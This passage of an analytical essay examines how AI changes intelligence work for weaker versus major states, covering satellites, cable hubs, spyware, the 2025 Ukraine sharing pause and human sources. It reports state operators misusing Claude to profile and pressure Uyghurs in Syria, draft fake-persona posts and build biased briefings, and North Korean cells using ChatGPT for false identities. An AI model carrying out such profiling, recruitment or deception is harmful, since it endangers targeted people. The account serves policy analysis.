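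The invented match was one of at least eight inaccuracies, and the others look like ordinary human mistakes. The report gave 5,000 as the number of Dutch officers at an earlier match in Amsterdam. Dutch police told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that their figure of 5,000 referred to a match in Paris. The report also described Maccabi fans throwing innocent people into a river, but the only person known to have gone into the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case against the fans. He also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the intelligence commander did not help prepare the report.

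The committee had advised a ban on visiting fans eight days before it received this report, so the false match did not cause that advice. But the committee meant to use the report to reconsider the matter from the beginning, and nobody in the force caught the error, which they could have found by checking any football website.

A model's errors about secrets are much harder to catch than its errors about public facts. If it claims that a foreign minister privately opposes a treaty, there is no public record to check. Analysts test such claims against a second source, as they did when they compared Penkovsky's manuals with the U-2's photographs of Cuba. A weaker state often has only one source, so even if it buys the same model as a major power, it has less to check the output against.

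Sorting very large collections for rare targets can also produce many false alarms. Part of Lakana 360, for example, infers secret meetings. Suppose that 500 of the 25 million SIM cards belong to people who meet in secret, and that the software catches 450 of them but wrongly flags one innocent card in a thousand. It then flags about 25,000 innocent cards, and fewer than 2 in 100 of its suspects are genuine. A better model raises fewer false alarms, but the rarer the real targets are, the lower the error rate has to be. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Services of that kind may tolerate many false suspects, but a government that uses similar output to decide whether its neighbour is preparing a war can't.

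### Planted material

AI also makes it easier to feed false material to other people's analysts. The S2T user who classified posts in batches of 25 was building a stock of more than 255 invented accounts and had Claude write posts for personas that seemed to support or oppose the Iranian government. Anthropic shut this down at the pilot stage. An Iranian security unit separately ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Nobody has shown that the invented accounts reached that unit's data, but a program that measures opposition by counting posts will also count AI-written ones unless analysts can reliably remove them.

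Documents can deceive analysts in the same way. Anthropic traced another operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation impersonated a real Swiss organisation, published human rights reports under its name and wrote testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the United Nations. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered it. If they did, an analyst in a small foreign ministry who asked a model to summarise the session would have received a fluent summary that presented the speakers as independent witnesses, although a foreign government had written their testimony.

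Mali's intelligence service deals with such material every day. According to allAfrica's *Le Timbuktu Institute analyse l'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans la guerre informationnelle* (2026), the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, has studied generative AI in the Malian conflict, covering JNIM jihadists, their separatist allies and the authorities in Bamako.

Intelligence services that rely on public sources are the most exposed to deception, because anyone can post a false video, while planting a false document in a ministry's closed network takes a long and risky operation. Weaker states depend on public sources more than major powers do, so AI increases both how much they can read and how much of it may be false.

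### Leaders who do not want the report

Good analysis can also fail at the last step, when officials decide whether to trust it. Translating the American warnings about Ukraine faster would not have made German and French officials trust them in 2022.

Automation can make this worse when a service builds its leaders' opinions into the software. The religious-affairs operator told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to describe the Tibetan administration in exile as illegal and separatist. A separate Chinese system, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a contractor with government clients, processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. It put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations" and recast critical reporting as hostile. An official who reads only these briefings learns little about why foreigners object to a policy. Whoever writes the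 instructions for an automated pipeline sets the tone of every report, whereas someone on a team of analysts might have explained the objections.

Major powers also struggle with politicised intelligence. In February the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products from the past decade, saying they were not independent of politics. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that the current campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances instead politicises intelligence, by teaching analysts to keep silent. The extra labour that AI models provide does not help with either the bias Ratcliffe alleges or the fear Curlee describes. Even when an unwelcome conclusion comes from a model, a director can still fire the officer who asked it the question.

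A weaker state could in principle do better here than a major power, because a small service needs no new technology to use what it knows if its leader listens. It is doubtful that weaker states have such leaders more often. The Malian and Iranian services in Anthropic's cases spend much of their effort on their governments' domestic critics, which suggests their leaders worry about opponents at home at least as much as about foreign states.

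### Services that collect more than they can read

The largest services have the most unanalysed material. The best-documented example is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery for the American government. It says it receives more data every day than its analysts can process. Its director, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in April that the volume will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and called AI tools for processing it a national security imperative.

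One gain has been measured. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) sorted through 40 percent more sensor imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, software that detects objects in pictures. If NGA repeated that gain every year until 2032, it would sort about seven and a half times as much as now and catch up with its data. If the gain came only once, the share of imagery that its analysts sort would fall by more than half as the volume of imagery grew.

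The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has also begun to issue some products made without human work. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* describes a standard label that tells commanders and the president when no human has worked on a product. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects last year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards while analysts do the thinking. He also said that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

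Those standards are themselves an advantage, because a service that has written down what a sound report looks like, and employs people who can tell when a draft falls short, can give a model a useful checklist and catch its mistakes. The Chinese offices also had templates, but in its account Anthropic mentions formatting and terminology and no check on whether the contents were true.

The amount of unreviewed material overstates what a large service could gain by processing it, because services review the most promising material first. Of the audio that the FBI had not reviewed, 1.1 million hours concerned counterintelligence and only 47,000 hours counterterrorism, probably because the bureau put terrorism first. Reviewing the rest would have added less per hour than reviewing the urgent recordings did. However, some of the value of unreviewed material appears only when software links it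 to other records. Lakana 360 does this kind of linking for Mali.

The same software would be far more useful to China, whose Salt Typhoon hackers took American call records that Beijing could never have obtained by compulsion. Mali and China can both get a model that writes a program to turn phone numbers into names, contacts and suspected meetings. Such a program would produce dossiers on Malians in Bamako or on American officials in Washington, but only China has the American records to run it on.

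## Collecting what is not public: satellites, networks and partners

China's hackers took the American call records from the phone companies' systems, and a weaker state could in principle do the same. Other secrets require access that hacking rarely provides, such as a satellite over a missile base, a cable station on home soil or a better-informed ally willing to share. AI models can analyze this intelligence, but a state still has to build, buy or borrow the means to collect it.

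### Reconnaissance satellites

An optical reconnaissance satellite is a telescope pointed at the ground, and the size of its mirror limits the detail it can show. The smallest detail it can separate is about 1.22 × λ × h / D, where λ is the wavelength of light, h the satellite's height and D the mirror's diameter. From 500 kilometres up, in green light, a mirror 1.1 metres wide separates details of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Separating details of 10 centimetres from the same height takes a mirror about 3.4 metres wide, which is larger than the Hubble Space Telescope's. AI can sharpen a blurred picture, but it guesses the missing detail from similar pictures, so it cannot tell an analyst whether a particular launcher is loaded.

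Timing is the other constraint. A satellite at that height circles the earth about 15 times a day while the planet turns underneath, so it may pass within sight of a given airfield only once or twice a day, sometimes in darkness or above cloud. Radar satellites can image the ground in both conditions, and a large fleet shortens the wait between passes. The Finnish company ICEYE operates 54 radar satellites, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Financial Times report from January 2026.

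According to the same article, NATO's largest joint space project, a $1 billion programme code-named Aquila, pools data from the surveillance satellites of 18 nations. Carlo Masala, a professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, told the Financial Times that Europe would need at least 15 years to match the United States. He considered surpassing Russia the more sensible aim and thought Europe could do it within three to four years.

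Governments without their own imaging satellites can buy pictures from companies. It is harder to buy warning of missile launches, which depends on satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within seconds. Very few states have such satellites, and there is no comparable commercial market for launch warning.

### Cables and companies on home soil

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why some states can collect so much intelligence from their own territory. They treat finance and the internet as networks of nodes joined by ties. Businesses tend to join the node that already has the most ties, because it is cheaper and connects them to more people, so a few nodes grow into hubs through which most traffic passes. These hubs form for commercial reasons, but a state with legal or physical control over one can watch what passes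 through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these uses the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

A simple example shows how large the first advantage can be. Suppose 200 countries exchange messages and every message passes through one of them. That hub country can observe messages between all 19,900 pairs of countries, while any other country can observe only those between the 199 pairs that include itself. Real networks have several hubs and many routes around them, so the advantage is smaller than a hundred to one.

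About 300 undersea cables carried 97 percent of internet traffic between continents when Farrell and Newman wrote. In 2008 a ship's anchor severed two of these cables near Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through Northern Virginia. That is hard to believe given how much Chinese traffic stays in China, but much of the world's traffic did pass through the United States.

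The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, copied data at the stations where cables come ashore and at the exchanges where networks meet. It also used equipment owned by the phone company AT&T to reach other firms' traffic. Under the PRISM programme, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called this "a home game for us".

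The banking network SWIFT illustrates both effects. By 2016 it carried 6.5 billion payment messages a year for about 11,000 institutions. In 1992 it refused to share its records with international investigators. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 European law, passed under American pressure, forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

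A state can't buy such a position, because it depends on territory, law and other people's business decisions. Some weaker states have one because of their geography. Egypt, for example, lies on the route of cables between Europe and Asia. Control also requires suitable institutions. European privacy law limits the data internet companies may keep, so European governments have less to demand from them. China built its own hubs by excluding American companies, but Farrell and Newman think this would be much harder for small states and liberal democracies.

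Encryption has weakened the advantage since 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden disclosed these programmes. Encrypted traffic is of little use until someone can decrypt it. Legal power over companies has lost less of its usefulness because many of them hold readable copies of their customers' messages.

AI probably strengthens hub states more than others, since they have the most unread material. Hosted AI models are also becoming hubs. Much of what outsiders know about Mali's surveillance platform and Iran's naval handbooks comes from Anthropic, which could see what its users had typed. An intelligence service that uses a model hosted by an American company shows that company what it wants to know, and American law could presumably compel the company to share the records. So a loss of secrecy may partly offset the labour a weaker state gains from AI, unless the state runs an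 open-weight model on its own machines.

Farrell and Newman also set out limits to their argument. States with few connections to the world economy, such as North Korea, are harder to watch through it. The more a hub state exploits its position, the more reason others have to leave its networks, as Russia showed when it began looking for payment systems outside Western control.

### Sharing partnerships

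For most states, the cheapest way to get access to a satellite or a hub is through an ally that has one. Farrell and Newman found that America's European allies lacked its position in the network and relied heavily on its willingness to share. The closest partnership is the Five Eyes, in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand pool intercepted communications. It grew out of an Anglo-American agreement of 1946 and has added no members since Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956.

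Intelligence partnerships depend on exchange. *What Just Happened*, an analysis on the American law and policy site Just Security, explains that a partner who receives more and better intelligence usually gives more in return. Ukraine could offer Washington material on Russia that only Ukraine could collect. Australia's contributions include the land for a joint satellite station at Pine Gap, in its central desert. Money does very little to secure such partnerships. Each side also has to trust the other to keep its secrets, and services normally stop sharing when they doubt this or when a partner uses the material to abuse human rights.

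AI could make a small service a more attractive partner. Mali's Bambara-speaking officers could use a model to turn more intercepted calls into reports that other services want. But AI also makes it easier for hackers to steal a small ministry's data. Allies share less with a partner whose network leaks, so poor security exposes a state's own secrets and also reduces what it learns from others.

### The American pause in March 2025

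Ukraine is the best available test of how far AI and purchased data can make up for missing access. The American company Palantir began supplying it with software for combining images and sensor reports in 2022. Ukraine also had commercial satellite images and, unusually, reports from its own public. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a study from the American think tank CSIS, cites one estimate that 260,000 Ukrainians used a government app to report Russian positions in the first month of the invasion.

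President Trump and President Zelenskyy quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. On 5 March the Trump administration announced that it had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, though Okrainec (2025), in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration*, dates the start to 3 March. On 6 March Ukrainian forces lost access to the satellite images they received from the American company Maxar through a US government system (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025, *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US*, ABC News). The United States ended the suspension on 11 March.

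The pause was partial. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025* (Harward, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a daily report from the Institute for the Study of War, cites two American defence officials who told CNN that Washington was still sharing intelligence that helped Ukraine defend itself, but less of the intelligence it could use to strike Russian forces. Ukraine could reportedly still get the images it bought through its own accounts.

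| What Ukraine lost | Effect that officials or soldiers reported | What it still had |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial images bought by the US government | Harder to plan long-range strikes; some battle software stopped working fully | Images from its own accounts; French imagery |
| Detection of Russian warplanes as they took off | Less time to warn civilians and troops | Its own radars, which detect aircraft later |
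| Satellite data on targets for HIMARS rockets | Strikes far behind the front badly reduced | Drones and public reports |

*Hundreds of Dead*, Shuster's Time magazine article from Kyiv, cites five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers who said the pause had helped the Russians advance. One of them said it had caused hundreds of Ukrainian deaths. Kursk, the Russian region where Ukraine had held territory since August 2024, was the worst affected. Soldiers there told The New York Times that the lack of American intelligence was "especially problematic", according to Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025). Western partners who had helped receive and process satellite intelligence also left the military headquarters in Kyiv.

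Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* reports that some soldiers called the loss of imagery "an inconvenience". The Institute for the Study of War could not verify the claims about the battlefield, and Ukrainska Pravda's *ISW* (2025) quotes its judgement that a direct link between the pause and the collapse in Kursk was unclear. Russia had massed enough troops there by late 2024 and had been pushing the Ukrainians back for months. Washington had also frozen weapons deliveries, so nobody can fully separate the effect of losing intelligence from that of the expected loss of ammunition.

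The night of 7 March shows the difficulty. Russia launched 145 drones, a cruise missile and two ballistic missiles. Ukraine shot down the cruise missile and 79 of the drones but neither ballistic missile. Late warning could explain the failure, but so could a shortage of Patriot interceptors, which Ukraine needed to stop the ballistic missiles. On the same night, Ukrainian drones hit an oil refinery more than 800 kilometres from the border. The attackers could use old images because a refinery does not move.

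The difference between a refinery and a bomber explains much of the mixed record. In the terms of the earlier calculation, Ukraine's AI labour stayed the same while its access fell. Labour can partly replace access when information stays useful for weeks, as it does for a refinery, because analysts can piece it together from old images, public reports and maps. News that a bomber has just taken off is useful for perhaps an hour, and analysts cannot work it out from older material.

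### What replaced American intelligence

Kyiv had begun to diversify before the pause. In late February 2025 its military intelligence directorate signed an agreement with Safran.AI, part of a French defence group, for a platform to combine and analyse French satellite images. Here AI raised the value of a substitute, but this depended on France having the satellites and being willing to share their images.

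Other partners also collected intelligence. Britain flies three Rivet Joint aircraft that intercept Russian communications, France has satellites that pick up radio and radar signals, and Germany and Italy provide radar images. Euromaidan Press reports that Japan also shared radar images with Ukraine, the first time it had given such sensitive imagery to any foreign country.

In January 2026 President Macron said that France was providing two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence (Reuters, *Macron says France now providing two thirds of intelligence to Ukraine*, 2026). A month earlier Kyrylo Budanov, who has since become Zelenskyy's chief of staff, had said that Ukraine was still critically dependent on Washington for satellite imagery and early warning. Both could be right if Macron meant the volume of intelligence and Budanov meant the part Ukraine most needed. Budanov also urged Europeans to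 rebuild their networks of human sources because he thinks they expect too much from technology.

American intelligence sharing was back at full strength by August 2026, according to *'Everybody loves a winner'* (Livingstone, 2026). In a second dispute, Ukrainian officials said on 14 October that the United States appeared to have stopped passing on some important intelligence (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*). *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) describes ballistic missiles striking before the alerts sounded on several nights that month. *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* (Raufoglu) reports that Zelenskyy said partners had given no advance warning, while Trump said sharing continued. The gap in warning is well described, but its cause remains in dispute because Washington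 has not confirmed a cutoff.

A ballistic missile fired from 300 kilometres away lands about four minutes later. A satellite that detects the launch gives people most of that time to reach shelter, while a ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Bohdanets (2026), in *Can Europe Fill the Gap?*, concludes that Ukraine depends on the United States for fewer kinds of intelligence than people often assume. Europe can replace American intercepts and imagery if it coordinates its supplies, but for now only the United States can provide missile warning from space.

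AI models improved enormously between March 2025 and October 2026, and Ukraine had every reason to use the best it could get. But it still had the same vulnerability, because it had no launch-detecting satellites to supply a model with data. This is the clearest evidence that a missing input can hold back a weaker state however much AI labour it has. It applies to only a small part of intelligence work, though, because most secret information stays useful for longer than four minutes.

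### Satellite pictures for sale

The best argument against treating access as fixed is that companies already sell a good deal of it. In 1962 only the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites. Today Maxar alone has contracts with the US government and "dozens of allied and partner nations", according to a statement quoted in DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025). ICEYE has signed contracts with the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Portugal, and has formed a joint venture with the German arms company Rheinmetall to make radar satellites in Germany.

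CSIS argues that information was hard to get during the Cold War, and states took extraordinary risks to obtain it, whereas now it is easy to get but hard to process. If so, AI removes the main remaining obstacle, and small services should gain a great deal. The study's best example is the poisoning of the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny in 2020. Bellingcat, a small private group of investigators, used leaked phone records and flight data to identify the Russian officers who had followed him, without satellites or a human source inside their service.

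The Bellingcat case depended on Russia failing to protect its own data, and a more careful state might not make that mistake. The study concludes that open sources cannot fully replace secret collection, and the months before the invasion of Ukraine support that conclusion. Anyone could buy commercial satellite images of the Russian build-up, but the images could not show what the Kremlin had decided, and the German and French governments remained unconvinced that Russia would invade.

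The market narrowed the gap in imagery, probably by a lot, since many states went from having no pictures to having good ones. It narrowed the gap in knowledge of intentions much less, and major powers also gained from it. In March 2025 Ukraine lost access to images that the US government had bought in bulk and shared with its partners, which is why the US could withdraw them within a day. Ukraine's own accounts stayed open. A state is therefore safer relying on its own contract than on an ally's, and safer still with its own satellite, although the United States also licenses the companies that sell from its territory.

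Farrell and Newman found that Washington used the internet to watch others but rarely to shut them out, partly because it lacked the legal means to make technology companies do so. It didn't need such means to shut others out of satellite imagery, because it was the customer.

### Spyware for sale

Commercial spyware goes further, since it gives buyers access to information that people are trying to hide. Products such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO, let a government read a phone's messages, follow its location and switch on its microphone. Previously, only states with skilled hackers could do this.

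Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that around 100 countries, about half the world's states, had bought commercial hacking software, up from 80 in 2023, as SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns "Cybersecurity Naivety" Must End* (2026) reports. SC Magazine UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks* adds that the targets now include bankers and wealthy executives as well as journalists and dissidents. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, suspects only 49 governments of having sophisticated spyware or data-extraction tools, but its survey of internet freedom covers only about 70 countries, which explains part of the difference. Lawfare, a site on national security law, points out that buyers, sellers and export licences are all hidden, so every count is an estimate. *Cyber Mercenaries*, an article from Georgetown University, put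 the market at about $12 billion in 2023, with sales concentrated among a few companies. Some states bought spyware after Snowden's disclosures, so America's use of its network position helped create customers for the industry.

Spyware has almost certainly given weaker states access to secrets they could not reach before. NSO's Pegasus infected the phone of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, in 2021. Later that year it was found on the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who worked in Uganda or on Ugandan affairs. Nobody has publicly proved which customers were responsible, but the victims' states were stronger than many of NSO's clients. A report of AI giving a small intelligence service this kind of access would be good evidence that AI narrows the gap.

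However, many buyers use the software against their own critics. Freedom House finds that at least 19 of the 48 governments it has identified as pursuing exiles abroad also use commercial spyware. Spying on an exiled journalist seldom reveals a rival government's secrets. Strong states also have their own hackers and can regulate the sellers. The 100 buyers have therefore moved closer to the major powers in phone hacking, where they started from almost nothing, but have probably closed the gap less in collecting the kinds of secrets that decide foreign policy.

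### Sellers who can switch off the service

Spyware sellers and their governments also keep much of the power over buyers. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist, and Israel reportedly cut the list of countries its companies could sell hacking tools to from 102 to 37. When the infections of the State Department phones became public a few weeks later, NSO said it had ended access for the customers concerned. Without updates, a buyer's spyware soon stops working, because phone makers keep fixing the flaws it uses.

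These measures did not shrink the market. The British estimate rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2026, presumably because buyers refused by one company found another. According to The Record, the agency's 2023 assessment predicted that controls on the trade would almost certainly lack international agreement and be hard to enforce. Sellers and their governments could deny a state a particular product, at least for a while, but could not stop the capability from spreading.

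Companies sell AI models in much the same way as satellite images and spyware. The maker of a hosted model can close an account as abruptly as the United States cut off Ukraine's access to Maxar's images in March 2025. A weaker state that rebuilds its intelligence service around one such model takes on the same risk. The comparison fails for open-weight models, because a downloaded model keeps the abilities it had when it was downloaded, while battlefield images go out of date within days and spyware within months.

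## Human sources and counterintelligence

To get a source inside a foreign cabinet office, an intelligence service has to find someone who knows the secret, persuade that person to pass it on and keep the arrangement hidden, sometimes for decades. It can't buy such a source from a company. The people who recruit and handle sources are called case officers, and counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping foreign case officers and their sources. AI helps with both kinds of work, so its effect on the gap between states depends on whether weaker states gain more from using it to recruit abroad or to watch for spies at home.

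### How a service recruits someone

Thomas Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) divides a case officer's work into spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling. Mulligan, now a researcher at RAND, spent about six years at the CIA, including time running sources in Latin America.

Suppose a service wants to know when a neighbour's new submarine will be ready. Spotting means listing people who work at the shipyard or the naval ministry. Assessing means finding out what each of them knows and why they might help. Officers sum up the usual motives as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail material) and ego. Developing means building a relationship, often over months of dinners and conferences. Recruiting means asking them for secrets. Handling is everything afterwards, including questions, payment, safe ways to pass material, and checks that the source is not lying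 or working for the other side.

AI helps most with spotting and assessing potential sources, which is largely reading. In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published a proposal for AI-assisted espionage. *The Digital Case Officer* describes software that searches social media, professional networks and leaked data, then scores people on their suitability, access and motivation. An officer in a small service could use it to rank a shipyard's engineers in an afternoon, with one who complains online about his salary near the top. But such software finds only people who appear in the data it searches. An engineer on a secret programme may have no public profile, and a service that holds stolen call records, as China's does, has a better chance of finding him.

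A model can also help an officer develop a relationship with a potential source. Mulligan suggests that officers consult a secure model as they would a colleague. Before a meeting, the officer would give it the target's social media posts and reports of earlier conversations, and it would advise on which topics to avoid, what objections to expect and even what to wear. Mulligan cites experiments in which models rival people at persuasion in narrow settings. Recruitment is very different, though, because a person who agrees to spy may be killed for it, a risk that participants in those experiments don't face.

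A model can help an officer handle a source by preparing questions for short meetings and comparing the source's reports with everything else the service knows. Mulligan would also let software hold the first conversation with walk-ins, people who turn up at an embassy and offer secrets. Many of the best sources began as walk-ins, but most walk-ins are deluded, lying or sent by a rival service, and an officer who meets one of those reveals his identity as an intelligence officer.

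### Why human sources might become more valuable

Mulligan expects AI to make human sources more important, because it makes other kinds of collection cheap and common. He points to encryption, which only governments and rich companies could once manage. Now anyone can download a nearly unbreakable encryption program for free, so having one gives a state little advantage over its rivals. He thinks satellite imagery has followed the same pattern, and that AI will extend it. The remaining advantage would then lie in information that machines cannot reach, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection. Human sources are hard to get, so other states cannot easily copy the advantage they provide.

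He compares this to betting on horses. Bettors compete against each other, so the first gamblers to use statistical models, in the 1980s, made fortunes. Today every serious bettor has such models, and the small edge that remains comes increasingly from human instinct.

The comparison with betting applies to a major power's lead but not to what a weaker state learns. A winning bet pays less when more people have backed the same horse, but a photograph of a Russian airfield is just as useful to Sweden if Norway has one too. Cheap technical collection could therefore leave a weaker state much better informed, even as it erodes the lead of the United States. Mulligan's premise is also too broad, because states can buy good imagery but not warning of missile launches or control of a cable hub.

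He expects human sources to matter more for two other reasons. One is that AI could make deception easier. Suppose a ministry makes 10 important phone calls a day and uses AI to generate 100 convincing fakes. A foreign service that intercepts all 110 cannot tell which are real, but a source inside the ministry may know. The other is that AI could make electronic messages less secure, through better phishing or flaws in encryption software. Officers would then rely more on old methods such as the dead drop, a hiding place where one person leaves material for another to collect.

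The earlier calculation, which combined labour and access under a square-root rule, supports the idea that AI makes access more valuable. Without AI, one more unit of access adds about 0.5 to the output of either state. After both get 100 units of AI labour, it adds about 0.7 for the major power and 1.6 for the weaker state, which now has far more reading capacity than material to read. Mulligan writes for American officers and does not ask which states benefit most, but by this calculation a new human source is worth more to the weaker state, if it can recruit one.

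### Old networks and new ones

Services with old networks have an advantage because their sources have had time to rise. A source who joined a ministry at 25 may be running a department at 50, and computing power does not shorten the wait. An established service also has files for checking a new source's claims, money to pay the source and a record of getting people out when they are in danger.

That record matters because volunteers choose whom to approach. Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who supplied the missile manuals, approached the Americans himself in 1960 by handing a letter to two American students in Moscow. Someone in his position today would probably still go to a state that can protect him and act on what he knows, which usually means a major power. A better model does not make Mali or Paraguay more attractive to him.

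Source networks that took decades to build are hard for rivals to copy, but they can be lost quickly and are hard to replace. American officials told The New York Times in 2017 that China had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012.

AI reduces the time it takes to build a new network, but probably by less than it first appears, because officers still have to meet and check each source. For example, if each new source takes 1,000 hours of searching and failed approaches and 500 hours of meetings and checks, cutting the 1,000 hours to 50 lowers the total from 1,500 hours to 550. An officer could then recruit about 2.7 times as many sources. Even if the searching and failed approaches took no time, the officer could recruit only three times as many. A large service gains by the same factor as a small one, so the ratio between them does not change. The exception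 is a service with nobody who speaks the target's language or can travel to the country, which may go from no sources there to a few.

### An approach to Uyghurs in Syria

The best-documented attempt at AI-assisted recruitment was Chinese. The operator worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic and wanted to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters, members of a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The fighters had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that Beijing regards as terrorist.

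Anthropic found that the operator used other software to extract messages in bulk from the monitored WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Claude then turned the messages into profiles and scored how approachable each person seemed. The profiles noted money problems, separation from family, disillusionment with the cause, and relatives still in Xinjiang.

The operator then ran an outreach campaign over several days, offering payment for reports on the armed units. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised on what to say next. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking consultant, who checked the dialect, the military vocabulary and whether the approach suited the target's state of mind. At the end, Claude formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer.

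Basu (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that a few people can now run operations that once took large numbers of spies, engineers or hackers. In Syria, Claude did the work of only a translator, a researcher and perhaps a regional specialist, all of whom China could have hired. A small state might lack such people, and would then gain more from the same method.

The operator obtained profiles, a list of candidates and some conversations. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to spy, and it has only low confidence in its judgement that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused some requests, including those for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale. An operator using an open-weight model might not have faced those refusals.

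China can use relatives in Xinjiang to pressure someone only if its police can reach those relatives. Any government has this kind of hold over its own emigrants, but not over a foreign diplomat whose family lives safely at home. Pressure also tends to produce bad sources. SCSP cites former CIA officers who say blackmailed people are unreliable and may invent information or change sides at the first chance.

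Distance adds to this problem. The operator could not see whether the man at the other end served near a Uyghur unit, had a cousin who did, or was sitting in a Syrian security office. A person short of money has reason to exaggerate his access, and with his own model he could make up fluent reports as long as the payments continued. To check his claims, someone has to meet him, visit the place he describes or know another person there. A large service can presumably arrange that in Syria, but a small service that saved money by never sending anyone probably can't.

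### North Korean workers inside foreign companies

North Korea uses remote contact to place its own people inside foreign companies. These IT workers already answer to Pyongyang, so the difficulty is getting them hired, whereas an intelligence service has to win over a recruited source who already has access. Greg Schlomer of Microsoft estimates that the main group, Jasper Sleet, has thousands of operators in loosely connected cells. Employers give the workers logins, so they do not need to break in, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *North Korean Threat Groups Using AI in Remote Technical Employee Schemes* (2026) quotes Microsoft's description of their work as "sustained, large-scale misuse of legitimate access".

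AI supplies much of the false identity. TechBriefly's *AI lowering barriers for large scale cyberattacks Microsoft says* (2026) lists AI-generated names that are culturally plausible, CVs that match each advertisement, and polite messages to colleagues once the worker is hired. Jasper Sleet also used AI to put its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and to hide their accents in online interviews by changing their voices.

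*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes from the inside a cell with nine active members in Shenyang and Dalian, China. One recruit, who used the name Jasmine, had no technical skills and had never been in a job interview. Within days the cell had booked her to speak to a client's chief executive, because she was a "caller", chosen for her spoken English, while developers did the work. Members used ChatGPT to write her persona's life story and a timed five-minute introduction. They used a standard prompt to generate work histories without American employers, which a North American company would struggle to check. A shared workbook held about 1,200 prepared identities.

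These operations have produced a good deal of money and some secrets. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced the sentencing of two Americans for their part in a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 US companies, and earned more than $5 million for the regime. Over ten weeks in early 2024, one person in the scheme also copied technical data from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, including files marked as export-restricted under US law. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier indictment alleged earnings of at least $88 million over six years and extortion of employers with stolen source code.

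The defence contractor's files are the kind of secret an intelligence service wants, and North Korea could hardly have got a recruited source into the company so easily. But AI did not make the theft possible. The scheme began before ChatGPT existed, and it depended on people in the United States who kept hundreds of company laptops in their homes and connected them to remote-control devices, so that the workers appeared to be in America. Six helpers received nearly $700,000, roughly a seventh of the $5 million, for a physical presence that software could not provide. Since then, AI seems to have let North Korea use recruits like Jasmine, and so apply for more jobs with fewer skilled people.

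Working remotely exposes many of the fake workers. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes five suspected cases that the security company Huntress investigated this year. Two employees of one company sent in photographs of Chinese identity cards with identical damage on the back, because both photographs showed the same card. Three supposedly Chinese workers were busiest at midnight Greenwich time, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang. Better image software will remove such flaws from the photographs, and AI agents could do some of the work at more plausible hours, but employers can also ask new hires to come to the office.

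The cell had the same weakness. People who have never met their colleagues have trouble noticing that one of them does not belong. McKenzie, an outsider, won members' confidence online and was invited to the cell's two private chat workspaces.

The method also gives access to only some secrets. A remote developer sees the code and files that the employer shares with developers, which can include valuable technology, but does not hear what ministers say to each other. Governments also rarely hire officials without meeting them. North Korea may therefore have narrowed the gap in industrial and military technology somewhat, while learning little more about political decisions in Seoul or Washington.

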